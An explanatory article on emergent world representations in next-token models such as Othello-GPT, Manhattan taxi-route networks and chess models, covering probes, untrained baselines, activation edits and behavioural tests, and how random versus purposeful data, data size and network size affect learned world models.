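# How training data, model size and training time shape emergent world representations

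## What is an emergent world representation, and how is it measured?

An emergent world representation is a pattern inside a neural network from which an observer can read the situation behind the network's input, even though the network wasn't trained to report that situation. Such representations are usually studied in networks that learn to predict the next item, or "token", in a sequence. The sequence might be a record of game moves or a list of driving directions, which gives only partial information about the board or street map behind it. This hidden situation is called the world state. A network could predict the next token fairly well by storing many correlations between tokens. It could also compute the world state and use it to predict, since the state determines what can come next. Which it does, and how accurately it computes the state, may depend on the training data, the size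 of the network and the length of training.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines an emergent world model by conditions that an experimenter can check. A network contains a world model if some simple function maps its internal activity to a simplified version of the world state. The world model is learned only if no equally simple function could extract the same information directly from the input, and emergent only if none could extract it from the output. Both conditions exclude trivial cases. For example, a network trained to label reviews as positive or negative will carry information about sentiment, but that information can be read from its output. A further condition, causality, requires the network's output to depend on the representation. In this literature, "emergent" does not mean that the representation appears suddenly.

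### The running example: Othello-GPT

Much of the method in this field comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained on records of Othello games in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player who cannot make such a move loses the turn.

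The network's only input is the sequence of squares on which the players placed their discs. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The input doesn't include the discs' colours or which discs were flipped, and the tokens don't indicate which squares are neighbours, such as B4 and C4.

Each token first becomes a list of 512 numbers. Eight layers then revise the list at each position in the sequence, drawing on that position and the ones before it. The lists that come out of each layer are the network's activations. A last step turns the final list into a score for each of the 60 squares, and training adjusts about 25 million weights so that the move actually played gets a higher score. The training set held 20 million games of random data, meaning that each move came from a uniform draw among the legal ones. (Li and colleagues also trained a copy on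 about 112,000 expert games.)

The world state is easy to define here, because any list of moves *m*₁, …, *m*ₜ leads to exactly one board, B(*m*₁, …, *m*ₜ), which gives each of the 64 squares one of three labels: black, white or empty. Occupancy is trivial to work out, since a square outside the centre is occupied if and only if it appears in the list. Colour is harder, because a disc may have changed colour several times since a player put it down, sometimes through a move at the other end of the board.

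The network's top-rated move was illegal in 0.01% of positions after training, compared with 93.29% before. To check whether it had only memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and trained again on 20 million of the rest. The error rate was 0.02%. Memorising whole games therefore cannot explain the performance, but this result alone does not show what the network computes instead.

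### Probes and the untrained baseline

To find out, Li and colleagues trained probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations as input and tries to output the state of one square, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The simplest kind is linear:

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the list of 512 activations and W holds three rows of learned weights, one row for each label. Each row yields a weighted sum, and the softmax function turns the three sums into probabilities. The other kind has two layers:

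p(x) = softmax(W₁ · ReLU(W₂x))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe combine features ("this is on and that is off"), whereas a linear probe can only weigh and add them. This extra power also makes the probe's success harder to interpret. A linear probe succeeds when the information is almost ready to use in the activations, but when only a two-layer probe succeeds, the probe may have computed part of the answer itself.

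A probe's error rate is meaningful only when compared with a baseline. On Othello boards, a probe that always answers "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time, but an error rate well below that is not enough to show a world representation. Li and colleagues also ran their probes on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, and the two-layer probe was wrong on only 25.4 to 26.4% of squares. Random weights scramble the list of moves without erasing it, and a probe can predict a good deal about a board from which squares the players have used. Only improvement on this untrained baseline of about 26% can count as a product of training. On the trained network, the two-layer probe's error fell to 1.7% at the best layer.

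The same problem arises outside board games. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues in general for comparing a trained network with randomised copies of the same architecture, because a comparison with random guessing doesn't separate what the network learned from structure that was already in its input. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) found that linear probes could read chemical properties of 32,054 molecules from a randomly initialised network nearly as well as from the same network after training. Only the trained network could generate useful molecules, so the probes failed to detect what it had gained from training.

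### "Mine" and "yours"

The error of linear probes on Othello-GPT never fell below 20%, compared with roughly 27 to 29% on the untrained copy. From this poor result, Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probe's low accuracy was due to its labels. The researchers kept the same trained network and changed only the labels, from black, white and empty to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. The linear probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

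This small change matters so much because a linear probe cannot multiply two features together. Let *s* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when *s* × *t* = +1. If the network stores *s* as a direction in its activations, that direction points towards "black" on Black's turns and "white" on White's turns. Over a whole game the two cancel, so a linear probe for colour finds almost nothing. A two-layer probe can compute the product, and the probes in the original experiment had probably learned to do this. The relative labels also suit the task better, since the rules for Black and White are identical once the colours are swapped.

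Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared these scores with a stricter baseline than the untrained network: a classifier that knows who placed each disc and when, but doesn't work out any flips. It got 80% of squares right, so a probe can score up to 80% without any knowledge of flips. In Garg's rerun, the linear black-or-white probe scored 74%, which is below the baseline. The two-layer probe scored 89%, which covers 45% of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score. The stronger evidence that the network tracks the game comes from the "mine" and "yours" labels, for which the baseline was 81% and the linear probe scored 99%, or 92% of the distance. Garg trained these probes on fewer positions than the original experimenters had, so the figures are, if anything, low.

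The random-network baseline is about 35% accuracy in Nanda and colleagues, but works out to about 73% in Li and colleagues. Always guessing "empty" would beat 35%, so the older 73% figure is the safer baseline for judging a trained network.

The relabelling also works in other versions of Othello. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that linear probes recover "mine", "yours" and "empty" in networks trained on several variants with altered rules or scrambled tokens. More generally, a linear probe may fail only because the experimenter tested for the wrong variable. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues that a successful probe doesn't prove that the representation is linear, because a linear probe can recover almost any smooth quantity from a wide enough set of random features.

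### Flipping one disc

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by editing the activations partway through the computation to see whether the output changes.

In a position with Black to move, a square may be legal only because a black disc there would trap a white disc on E6. Researchers can edit the network's activations until the probe reads E6 as black, without changing the input list of moves. If the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves, the square that depended on E6 should drop out of its predictions, and squares that are legal only on the altered board should appear. Otherwise, the edit should not produce these changes.

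Li and colleagues made the edit by gradient descent. They wrote the altered board as B′, measured the disagreement L between the probe's reading and B′, and moved the activations a small step in the direction that reduced it:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

This reverses the usual way of training a probe by keeping the probe fixed and changing the activations. They repeated the edit at five successive layers because, after a single edit, the next layer tended to restore the original disc from the unchanged record of moves.

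To score the result, they took as many of the network's top-rated moves as there were legal moves on the altered board, then counted as errors the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 test positions, the unedited network averaged 2.68 errors and the edited network 0.12. On a second set of 1,000, whose altered boards no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is stronger evidence because those boards lie outside the training distribution, so the right answers could not have come from a memorised link between positions and replies.

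With the linear representation, the edit simplifies to one addition per layer, x′ = x + αd, where d is the "mine" or "yours" direction for the chosen square. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 errors this way. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

However, the network probably doesn't rely only on the board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often identified the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Late in the game, few squares remain empty and most of them are playable, so a simpler rule of thumb may be enough. Edits to the board representation still worked in those positions (errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11), which suggests that the network uses both methods in parallel.

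### Tests of behaviour

To use probes and interventions, an experimenter needs access to a network's internals and must already have a good guess about what to look for. Behavioural tests require only the network's predictions.

The most common measure is the legal-move rate, the share of predicted moves that the rules allow. Researchers compute it in more than one way. Garg checked only the top-rated moves and found that 99.94% of Othello-GPT's were legal. The rate fell to 98.67% right after a player had lost a turn, which the game record does not mark. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that the network gives to illegal moves, which stays low for most of the game but rises to 7.1% by move 58. The first method ignores everything below the top choice, so it makes a network appear to make fewer errors than the second does.

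Either way, a model with no world representation can have a high rate. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each *n* discs high, until the grid is full. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. A "model" that always gives each column a probability of 1/7, regardless of the discs already played, predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states when *n* = 1,000. Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of states with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, and in all of those every move is legal.

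Vafa and colleagues prove that a model which is exactly right about the next token after every possible sequence has recovered the whole system of states and rules. The theorem does not justify relying on the legal-move rate, however, because a model that is nearly right about the next token is not necessarily nearly right about the world. Two different states can allow the same next move, and the same hundred moves after that, before their legal moves differ.

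So Vafa and colleagues proposed two tests that look further ahead, for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Both tests depend on which continuations the model accepts. A trained network gives every token a nonzero probability, so they count a continuation as accepted if each of its tokens gets more than a set threshold, 1% in their main experiments.

The compression test takes two different sequences that lead to the same state, such as two Othello openings that arrive at the same board, so the same continuations are valid after both. The tester draws 30 continuations from the model after the first sequence and checks whether the model also accepts them after the second. A single rejection fails the pair, and the score is averaged over many pairs.

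The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states. Some continuations must then be legal from the first state and illegal from the second, and the test uses the shortest of these, meaning those with no shorter prefix that already distinguishes the states. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the first sequence but not after the second. Precision is the share of continuations the model accepts after only the first sequence that are also legal after only the first sequence under the rules.

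Neither the compression test nor the distinction test is reliable alone. The Connect-4 model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 treats all sequences alike, so it would get a perfect compression score, but its distinction recall is zero. Othello-GPT trained on random games passed both tests, scoring 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The version trained on expert games scored 0.00 for compression.

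A low compression score is harder to interpret than a high one because the test is so strict. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) applied it to a network trained on taxi routes. The experiment kept the two opening routes fixed and lengthened the continuations by moving the destination farther away. Compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, yet in 99.8% of cases a readout of the network placed both routes at the correct shared intersection. The network had the right position at the moment of the test and seems to have lost it later, during the continuation. The opposite mismatch is also possible. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a lookup table could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly, and few people would say it has a model of the game. Because inner and outer measurements can disagree in both directions, it matters which one a claim about training rests on.

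### Data, size and training time

Researchers can use these instruments to study how three factors affect whether a world representation appears and how accurate it is. The first is the training data, including how much there is, whether it is random or purposeful, and its coverage, meaning the share of the world's possible states and transitions that appear in it. The second is the size of the network, usually given as its number of weights, or parameters. The third is the length of training, which researchers follow through checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training.

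These factors tend to vary together, even in work on toy worlds. The two Othello datasets differ in whether the players are trying to win (experts are, random players are not), but also in size, by a factor of nearly 180. Vafa and colleagues trained networks of two sizes on each of three kinds of taxi route through Manhattan, then analysed the size that best predicted unseen routes of each kind. Their network for shortest routes has 89 million parameters and was trained on 120 million tokens, while their network for random walks has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 4.7 billion tokens. Comparing these two networks therefore can't show whether a difference between them comes from the kind of route, the amount of data or the size of the network.

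The effects of training data, model size and training time are harder to separate in language models trained on web text. A model that reads its training text roughly once cannot train for longer without also seeing more data, and developers commonly train larger models on more text. Coverage is nearly impossible to measure, because nobody has a list of the world states that the web describes, or of the true state behind each sentence. With a board game or a synthetic city, an experimenter can hold two of these factors fixed, vary the third, and compare the network's activations with the real board or map at every step.

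## Do random sequences teach the world better than purposeful ones?

Most of the evidence favours random sequences over purposeful ones for learning the hidden state of a world. Networks trained on random moves usually represent the world more accurately than networks trained on expert games or shortest routes, and they make fewer errors when a sequence continues in an unusual way. It is harder to tell how much of this advantage comes from the randomness itself, because the random dataset was often much larger too.

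### Expert and random Othello games

Li and colleagues found that Othello-GPT predicted legal moves more reliably and represented the board much more accurately when trained on random games than on expert games. The expert-game network's top-rated move was illegal in 5.17% of positions, compared with 0.01% for the random-game network. The best two-layer probe got 9.4% of squares wrong in the expert-game network, compared with 1.7% in the random-game network. The 9.4% error rate is still far below the untrained baseline, so the expert-game network also learned to represent the board.

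The two networks also seem to use the board differently. Li and colleagues edited each network's representation of one square at a time and measured how much the probability of the top-rated move fell. In the random-game network, the squares that mattered were almost exactly the ones that make the move legal. In the expert-game network, many other squares also mattered. This fits the training data, since a move's legality depends on a few lines of discs, while its quality can depend on the whole position.

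The random-game network also performed well when Li and colleagues chose one of the four opening moves and withheld every game that began with it. But games with other openings can still reach some of the same boards, so this test doesn't show what happens when part of the world is missing from the data.

The comparison between experts and random players is confounded because the random dataset was nearly 180 times larger. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) suggests that the expert network did poorly because it had too few games. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello datasets of several sizes, which allows a fairer comparison. GPT-2's top prediction was illegal 17.7% of the time after training on 20,000 expert games and 26.8% of the time after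 20,000 random games. The other six models also made fewer errors with expert games. GPT-2's error rate was still 10.4% after two million random games, compared with 5.6% after the full expert set.

Yuan and Søgaard appear to have tested each model on the kind of game it was trained on, which could explain why these figures seem to reverse the original result. Expert games are more predictable, so a network can often find a legal move by choosing a popular one. At equal size, expert data may therefore help a network predict legal moves in expert games sooner without giving it a better representation of the board.

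Vafa and colleagues tested the two original networks outside the usual positions. Besides failing the compression test, the expert network did poorly on the distinction test, with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.27. The researchers then had each network play whole games, sometimes replacing its chosen move with a random legal one. Without replacements, both networks finished every game legally. When each move had a 1% chance of replacement, the expert network finished 66% of games legally, and when the chance was 10%, it finished 5% legally. The random-game network finished at least 97% of games legally, even when half of its moves were replaced.

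With a 1% chance of replacement per move, about 45% of 60-move games will contain at least one replacement. Since 34% of games failed, roughly three out of four games with a replacement went wrong. The expert network usually failed once a game departed from expert play. It is unclear whether training on more games by experts would have fixed this.

### Three kinds of taxi route

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence gives a starting intersection and a destination, then lists the moves between them as compass directions ("N", "SW" and so on). The network never receives the map and has to predict the next direction from the sequence so far.

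The researchers made three datasets:

- **Shortest paths:** the shortest route for each pair of pickup and drop-off points in real taxi records, giving 2.9 million sequences.
- **Noisy shortest paths:** the shortest routes after adding random "traffic" to the street lengths, repeated with 50 different traffic patterns, giving 31 million sequences.
- **Random walks:** routes that start at a random intersection and take random legal turns for 3 to 100 moves, giving 91 million sequences.

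All three networks did well on the usual tests. Their top-rated turns were legal nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe found the current intersection with 91%, 92% and 99% accuracy respectively. In addition, 97% of the routes that the shortest-path network generated for new pairs of intersections were the shortest possible.

The differences appeared in tests that covered moves further ahead. The compression scores were 0.10 for shortest paths, 0.05 for noisy shortest paths and 0.50 for random walks. Distinction recall, in the same order, was 0.20, 0.24 and 1.00. When random legal turns replaced 10% of the networks' moves, the share of valid routes fell to 8% for shortest paths and 3% for noisy shortest paths, but stayed at 100% for random walks. The random-walk network still completed 74% of its routes when three quarters of its moves were replaced.

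Even so, Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the networks had recovered the street map. They had each network generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, then drew the map the routes implied. When a route used a street that doesn't exist, the drawing algorithm added a street in the stated direction. It chose the endpoint, within a maximum distance, that let the rest of the route continue the longest. The map from the random-walk network had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers.

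The researchers also checked whether scattered mistakes could explain the strange map. They changed random moves in correct routes until errors were as common as in the network's routes, then drew a map from the altered routes. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so they took the strange one as evidence that the network's world model was incoherent.

### How an accurate internal map can produce a wrong drawing

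Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas studied the activations of the same random-walk network in *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026) and found that its internal map was very accurate. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave one direction in the activations per intersection. They then located the taxi by checking which intersection's average was closest to the current activations. For 99.6% of intersections, this method was right at least 90% of the time on new routes.

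The directions also contain the layout of the city. A linear regression predicted the latitude and longitude of intersections it had not been trained on with an R² of 0.988 for both, compared with 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude on an untrained network. Linear probes could also recover the streets. One probe for each compass direction predicted which intersection a move would lead to, and the probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training.

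To check that the network uses this map, the researchers chose two intersections that are each one move from the destination but require different moves to reach it. With the taxi at the first, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the second's. If the network relies on the representation, it should now choose the move that reaches the destination from the second intersection. This worked in more than half of the test cases for 94.0% of intersections.

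The illegal moves come from the way the network stores so many places. The directions for 4,516 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they have to overlap. This kind of overlapping storage is called superposition. If the signal for the true intersection has strength *s*, another intersection whose direction has cosine similarity *c* with the true one automatically receives a signal of *s* × *c*. The true intersection's lead is therefore

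lead = *s* × (1 − *c*)

The average similarity between an intersection and its nearest neighbour in this space is about 0.67. At a signal strength of 509, the level to which the researchers restored weak signals in some tests, the correct intersection leads such a neighbour by about 169. At 244, the median just before one common type of illegal move, it leads by only about 81. The noise in these directions was typically between 50 and 90, and thousands of intersections compete, so a wrong one can easily score highest.

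Most of these mix-ups don't lead to illegal moves. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, so the network usually confuses places where the same turns are allowed. It can then recover by using its record of earlier positions. An illegal move becomes likely when the position signal is so weak that the network confuses two places that have different streets.

This happens mostly far from the training data. Because random walks wander, their destination is typically only 9 moves from the start, compared with 32 for the pairs used to draw the map. The riskiest states are at least 60 moves into a route and still at least 20 moves from the destination. They make up 0.1% of states on random walks and 5.4% in the map test, but they account for 57.4% of the test's illegal moves. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) avoids part of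 this problem by testing only pairs up to 50 moves apart, since training on random walks does little to make a network learn long shortest routes.

Beckmann and colleagues confirmed the explanation by experiment. Weakening the position signal and adding noise made the network choose illegal moves in states where it had been correct. Strengthening the signal for the correct position after every move raised the share of routes without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691. The score is still well below 1, so this repair doesn't remove every failure.

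The explanation also suggests why the drawing looked so much worse than the one with random errors. If someone changes one move in a correct route, the rest of the route still fits the real streets, so the algorithm can often repair it with a short false street. If a network loses track of its position, its next moves may fit a different location. The algorithm then has to find a place where those moves are possible, which could be several blocks away.

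### Comparing the networks fairly

Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on all three taxi networks. In the table, "position edits" refers to the test with two intersections near the destination, and "detours" means replacing the network's choice with its least likely legal move about three quarters of the time.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
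| Parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Tokens in the dataset | 0.12 billion | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Tokens seen in training, with repeats | not reported | 8.4 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where most position edits work | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection predicted correctly by probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
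| Intersections whose full set of legal moves can be read out | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Routes completed despite detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The fair comparison is between noisy shortest paths and random walks, because those networks are the same size. The noisy-path network also saw nearly twice as many tokens in training, so neither size nor training time can explain why it scored 17.1% and the random-walk network 99.6%. The random-walk dataset does contain 2.8 times as many distinct tokens. That could account for some of the gap, but it is a far smaller imbalance than in Othello. (A narrower random-walk network, with about as many parameters as the shortest-path network, also reached 99.7%, though it trained for much longer.)

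The low decoding scores understate how much the other two networks represent, because they come from comparing activations with one average pattern per intersection. In a separate test on the shortest-path network, a trained linear probe found the position with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for the averages. So most of the information is there, but it is harder to read out in a simple and consistent form. Editing the position with the probe's directions worked only 20.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the averages. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't mean that this network has a map as usable as the random-walk network's.

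The networks trained on purposeful routes did learn which way to go. In all three networks, Beckmann and colleagues found a "goal compass", a pattern that encodes the direction to the destination. By editing it, they could steer the taxi in a chosen direction, with a median error of 25.8° for the network trained on shortest paths, 23.2° for noisy shortest paths and 18.1° for random walks. A random direction would be wrong by 90° on average.

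A map learned from random routes can support efficient ones. By default, the random-walk network takes long routes because it learned to imitate wandering. In one test, its successful routes were 3.7 times as long as the shortest ones. But the researchers found a single direction in its activations that controls how much its routes wander. Editing that direction cut the routes to 1.26 times the shortest length, while the share that reached the destination fell from 94.7% to 88.6%.

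### What shortest routes leave out

The usual explanation for the advantage of random data is that it covers more of the world. Purposeful sequences visit only a small part of it and rarely show what happens after a bad move.

A city with 16 intersections in a 4×4 grid has 24 two-way streets, which allow 48 one-way moves. A taxi's state includes both its current intersection and its destination, because its route has to end in the right place. Combining 48 moves with 16 destinations gives 768 transitions, or 720 after excluding the 48 in which the taxi drives away from a destination it has already reached.

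Suppose the training data contains one shortest route for every pair of intersections, and that routes to the same destination make the same next move whenever they pass through the same intersection. Then for each of the 16 destinations, each of the 15 other intersections has exactly one next move, so the data contains 16 × 15 = 240 transitions, a third of the total.

Including every equally short route helps, but it can't cover every transition. On any street, only one direction brings the taxi closer to a given destination. Shortest routes use only that direction, so they include at most 24 × 16 = 384 transitions, or 53%. The other 336 never appear in the data, however many times the network trains on it.

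Random walks can include all 720. As a rough estimate, 200 walks of 50 moves each would miss only a handful. They would also include examples of how a route continues after a wrong turn. In this city, a wrong turn makes a route at least two moves longer than the shortest one, so no shortest-path sequence with the same start and destination begins that way. This could explain why a few detours were enough to derail the networks trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths.

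The gaps are larger in Manhattan. The shortest-path dataset has 2.9 million routes, while the city has about 21 million ordered pairs of intersections, so the dataset covers roughly 14% of possible trips.

### Illegal moves and bad moves

Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the shortest routes in the small city together use all 48 one-way moves. A network could combine these moves into a complete map, but next-token prediction does little to reward this.

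A taxi in the top-left corner of the city is heading for the top-right corner. It can legally go east or south, while north and west lead out of the city. In shortest-path data, it always goes east, so neither the legal move south nor the illegal move north ever appears in this situation.

The training loss in a given state is

L = −Σ q(a) log p(a)

where q(a) is how often move *a* follows in the data and p(a) is the probability that the network gives it. The loss is lowest when p equals q. For shortest paths, that means giving east a probability of 1 and everything else 0. Any probability given to the street going south makes the loss worse, exactly as it would for a street that doesn't exist. In random data, every legal move appears and no illegal move does, so the best possible predictions separate the two. For random Othello games, where the player chooses evenly among the legal moves,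 they amount to a list of the legal moves.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026) make the same argument about chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. Networks trained on large sets of strong games seemed to follow the rules well but broke them more often after random openings.

Expert players occasionally make bad moves, but these give a network only weak evidence of which moves are legal. If a position has four legal moves and the player chooses at random, the chance that a given move never appears in 50 visits is 0.75⁵⁰, or less than one in a million. If experts play that move once in 1,000 visits, the chance that it never appears is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. A network would need to see the position thousands of times to learn that the move is allowed, unless it could infer this from similar positions.

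This also makes some behavioural tests unfair to networks trained on purposeful data. The compression and distinction tests depend on which continuations a network accepts, but training penalised these networks for accepting legal moves that nobody makes. A low score may partly reflect a learned bias towards good moves. The measurements of internal activations are therefore better evidence that random walks lead to a better map.

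### Evidence from other grids and mazes

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained networks of the same size on a million 4×4 grids each. One network learned to predict random walks. Another received a walk that visited every intersection once, then had to produce the shortest route between two of them. The intersections had new names in every sequence, so the networks couldn't memorise a single map and had to work out the layout from the walk.

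The random-walk network developed a clear map, and a linear probe could read the coordinates of intersections from its middle layers with an R² of about 0.93. From layer 8 onwards, it no longer needed the list of past directions. It still completed loops of 4 to 12 moves perfectly when the researchers erased those directions from the activations there. The shortest-path network depended on the directions throughout all 12 layers. It solved every problem of the kind it trained on, but only 3.6% of those that required crossing a 5×5 grid. The random-walk network predicted legal next steps on 5×5 grids 98.3% of the time.

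This experiment avoids the differences in network size and number of examples, but it changes the task as well as the data. The random-walk network learned from every step of the walk, while the shortest-path network was trained only on its answers. Further training with random walks as input helped the shortest-path network with unfamiliar routes, but it still relied on the list of directions. That could be because its task stayed the same, or because its first round of training had already fixed its method.

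*Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that choose their own path through a maze. Agents that explored to gain information formed accurate models of the maze's transitions and well-organised internal maps, while agents that pursued rewards had disrupted ones. Training the model on the paths of real mice produced the same difference.

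The most direct test of coverage comes from Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*. Their model learns how likely one location is to follow another after a given number of steps, rather than predicting the next token, and uses this to plan routes. The researchers varied how much of a maze the random walk could explore while keeping its length at four million steps. With a quarter of the maze available, one version of the planner reached its goal 9% of the time. This rose to 24% with half the maze, 56% with three quarters and 92% with all of it.

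A walk of only 100,000 steps through the whole maze still gave a 45% success rate, better than a walk 40 times as long through a quarter of it. This is partly unavoidable, since a planner has no information about areas that the walk never entered. But visiting every place isn't always enough. In a larger maze, a walk of 100,000 steps passed through each cell about 73 times, yet the planner reached its goal only 1% of the time. After four million steps, it succeeded 76% of the time.

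Kong and colleagues also compared expert and noisy data at a fixed training budget, using a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The noisy data came from an expert whose plans the researchers disturbed, with one in ten actions replaced by a random one. Their planner succeeded 90.8% of the time with only noisy data and 87.6% with only expert data. A mixture with 25% expert data gave the best result, 93.3%. But another planning method, LeWM, did better with expert data (71.0%) than with noisy data (63.3%), so the advantage of less purposeful data can depend on how a model learns from it.

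## Can more data make up for narrow data?

More data can make up for much of what narrow data leaves out, at least in chess. Chess is a good test because billions of human games are recorded online, while the expert Othello dataset was small. Networks trained on millions of these chess games represent the board accurately and rarely make illegal moves in ordinary play. They still make far more mistakes in positions that human players are unlikely to reach, even after training on 16 million games.

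### From 15,000 to 200,000 games

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2022), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues trained the same 12-layer network from scratch on 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 games. Their notation gives each move's start and destination squares but not the piece, so "f1b5" moves whatever stands on f1 to b5.

This let the researchers test the network without a probe. They gave it the first 51 to 100 moves of an unfamiliar game, then a start square, and checked whether its top-rated destination was legal. After "f1", for example, the network has to identify the piece there as a bishop and determine which squares it can reach. They ran the test with the piece the player actually moved next, and again with other pieces that could legally have moved.

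| | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal destination for the piece the player moved | 74.0% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| Legal destination for another movable piece | 65.5% | 85.8% | 91.9% |
| Same destination as the player chose | 26.7% | 42.2% | 52.0% |

The extra games helped most with the moves that people make. Over the whole range, the rate of illegal answers fell by a factor of 11 for the piece that the player moved, but only by a factor of about 4 for the other pieces.

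Toshniwal and colleagues also trained versions of the network on games in which some moves included the letter of the piece, so that they could enter "N" and see where the network placed a knight. The network was right 91.3% of the time after training on 15,000 games, 98.2% after 50,000 and 100% after 200,000. At 200,000 games, it still gave an illegal destination 6.9% of the time for pieces that the player had not chosen to move. These errors probably had more to do with how a piece could move than with where it was.

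### Sixteen million games

In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen suspected that the expert Othello network had done poorly because it was trained on too few games. The full study, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used 16 million human games from the chess website Lichess, more than 100 times as many as in the expert Othello set. The chess network read each game record one character at a time. A linear probe with "mine" and "yours" labels identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for an untrained network.

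The untrained score is so high partly because many squares are empty and many pieces never leave their starting squares. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) excluded both kinds of square from the test. The linear probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

Memorised games can't explain the result either. In a random sample of 100 of the network's games, every one had stopped matching any game in the training set by the tenth turn.

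This supports the suspicion about Othello, but it doesn't isolate the effect of data size, because the game changed too. Karvonen's first experiments also suggest that the number of games isn't the only thing that matters. A network trained on 5 million games played by Stockfish, a chess program, had a board accuracy of 99.2%, while a network of the same size trained on the 16 million human games had 98.6%.

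### An opponent that looks for mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity varied the amount and kind of chess data. They trained 24 networks with 86 million parameters each, using six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contained random games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The others contained 500,000 high-quality human games, 8 million games between Stockfish and other engines, and 16 million Lichess games.

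The first objective was ordinary next-token prediction. The second replaced the move played with a target that gave equal probability to every legal next token. The third and fourth combined each of these with training a board probe on the network's last layer.

On unseen games, the legal-move rate depended almost entirely on the amount of data. With 500,000 games it was between 94.65% and 96.71%, whether the games were random or human and whatever the objective. It rose to between 97.72% and 99.14% with 2 million games, and to between 99.75% and 99.98% with 8 million or more.

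To find errors that this measure misses, the researchers built an opponent that plays only legal moves but chooses them to provoke illegal replies. It picks

a* = argmax over legal *a* of [ max over illegal *b* of p(b | game so far, *a*) ]

On each turn, the opponent plays the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to any single illegal reply. The network always plays its most probable reply. The attack succeeds if the network ever makes an illegal move or wrongly signals that the game is over.

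The table shows the six networks trained on ordinary next-token prediction. The column for pieces leaves out squares that the probe correctly classified as empty. "Strong attack" is a variant that adds up the probability of all illegal replies instead of using only the most likely one. Each game began with ten moves from the network's own training data.

| Training games | Moves in the dataset | Legal-move rate | Pieces read correctly by a probe | Failed against random moves | Failed against the strong attack |
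|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 48 million | 96.3% | 60.1% | 95.4% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 194 million | 99.1% | 78.6% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 969 million | 99.9% | 88.1% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 human | 37 million | 96.4% | 74.7% | 82.3% | 100% |
| 8 million engine | 642 million | 99.8% | 88.6% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 16 million human | 1,138 million | 99.9% | 91.8% | 10.7% | 48.1% |

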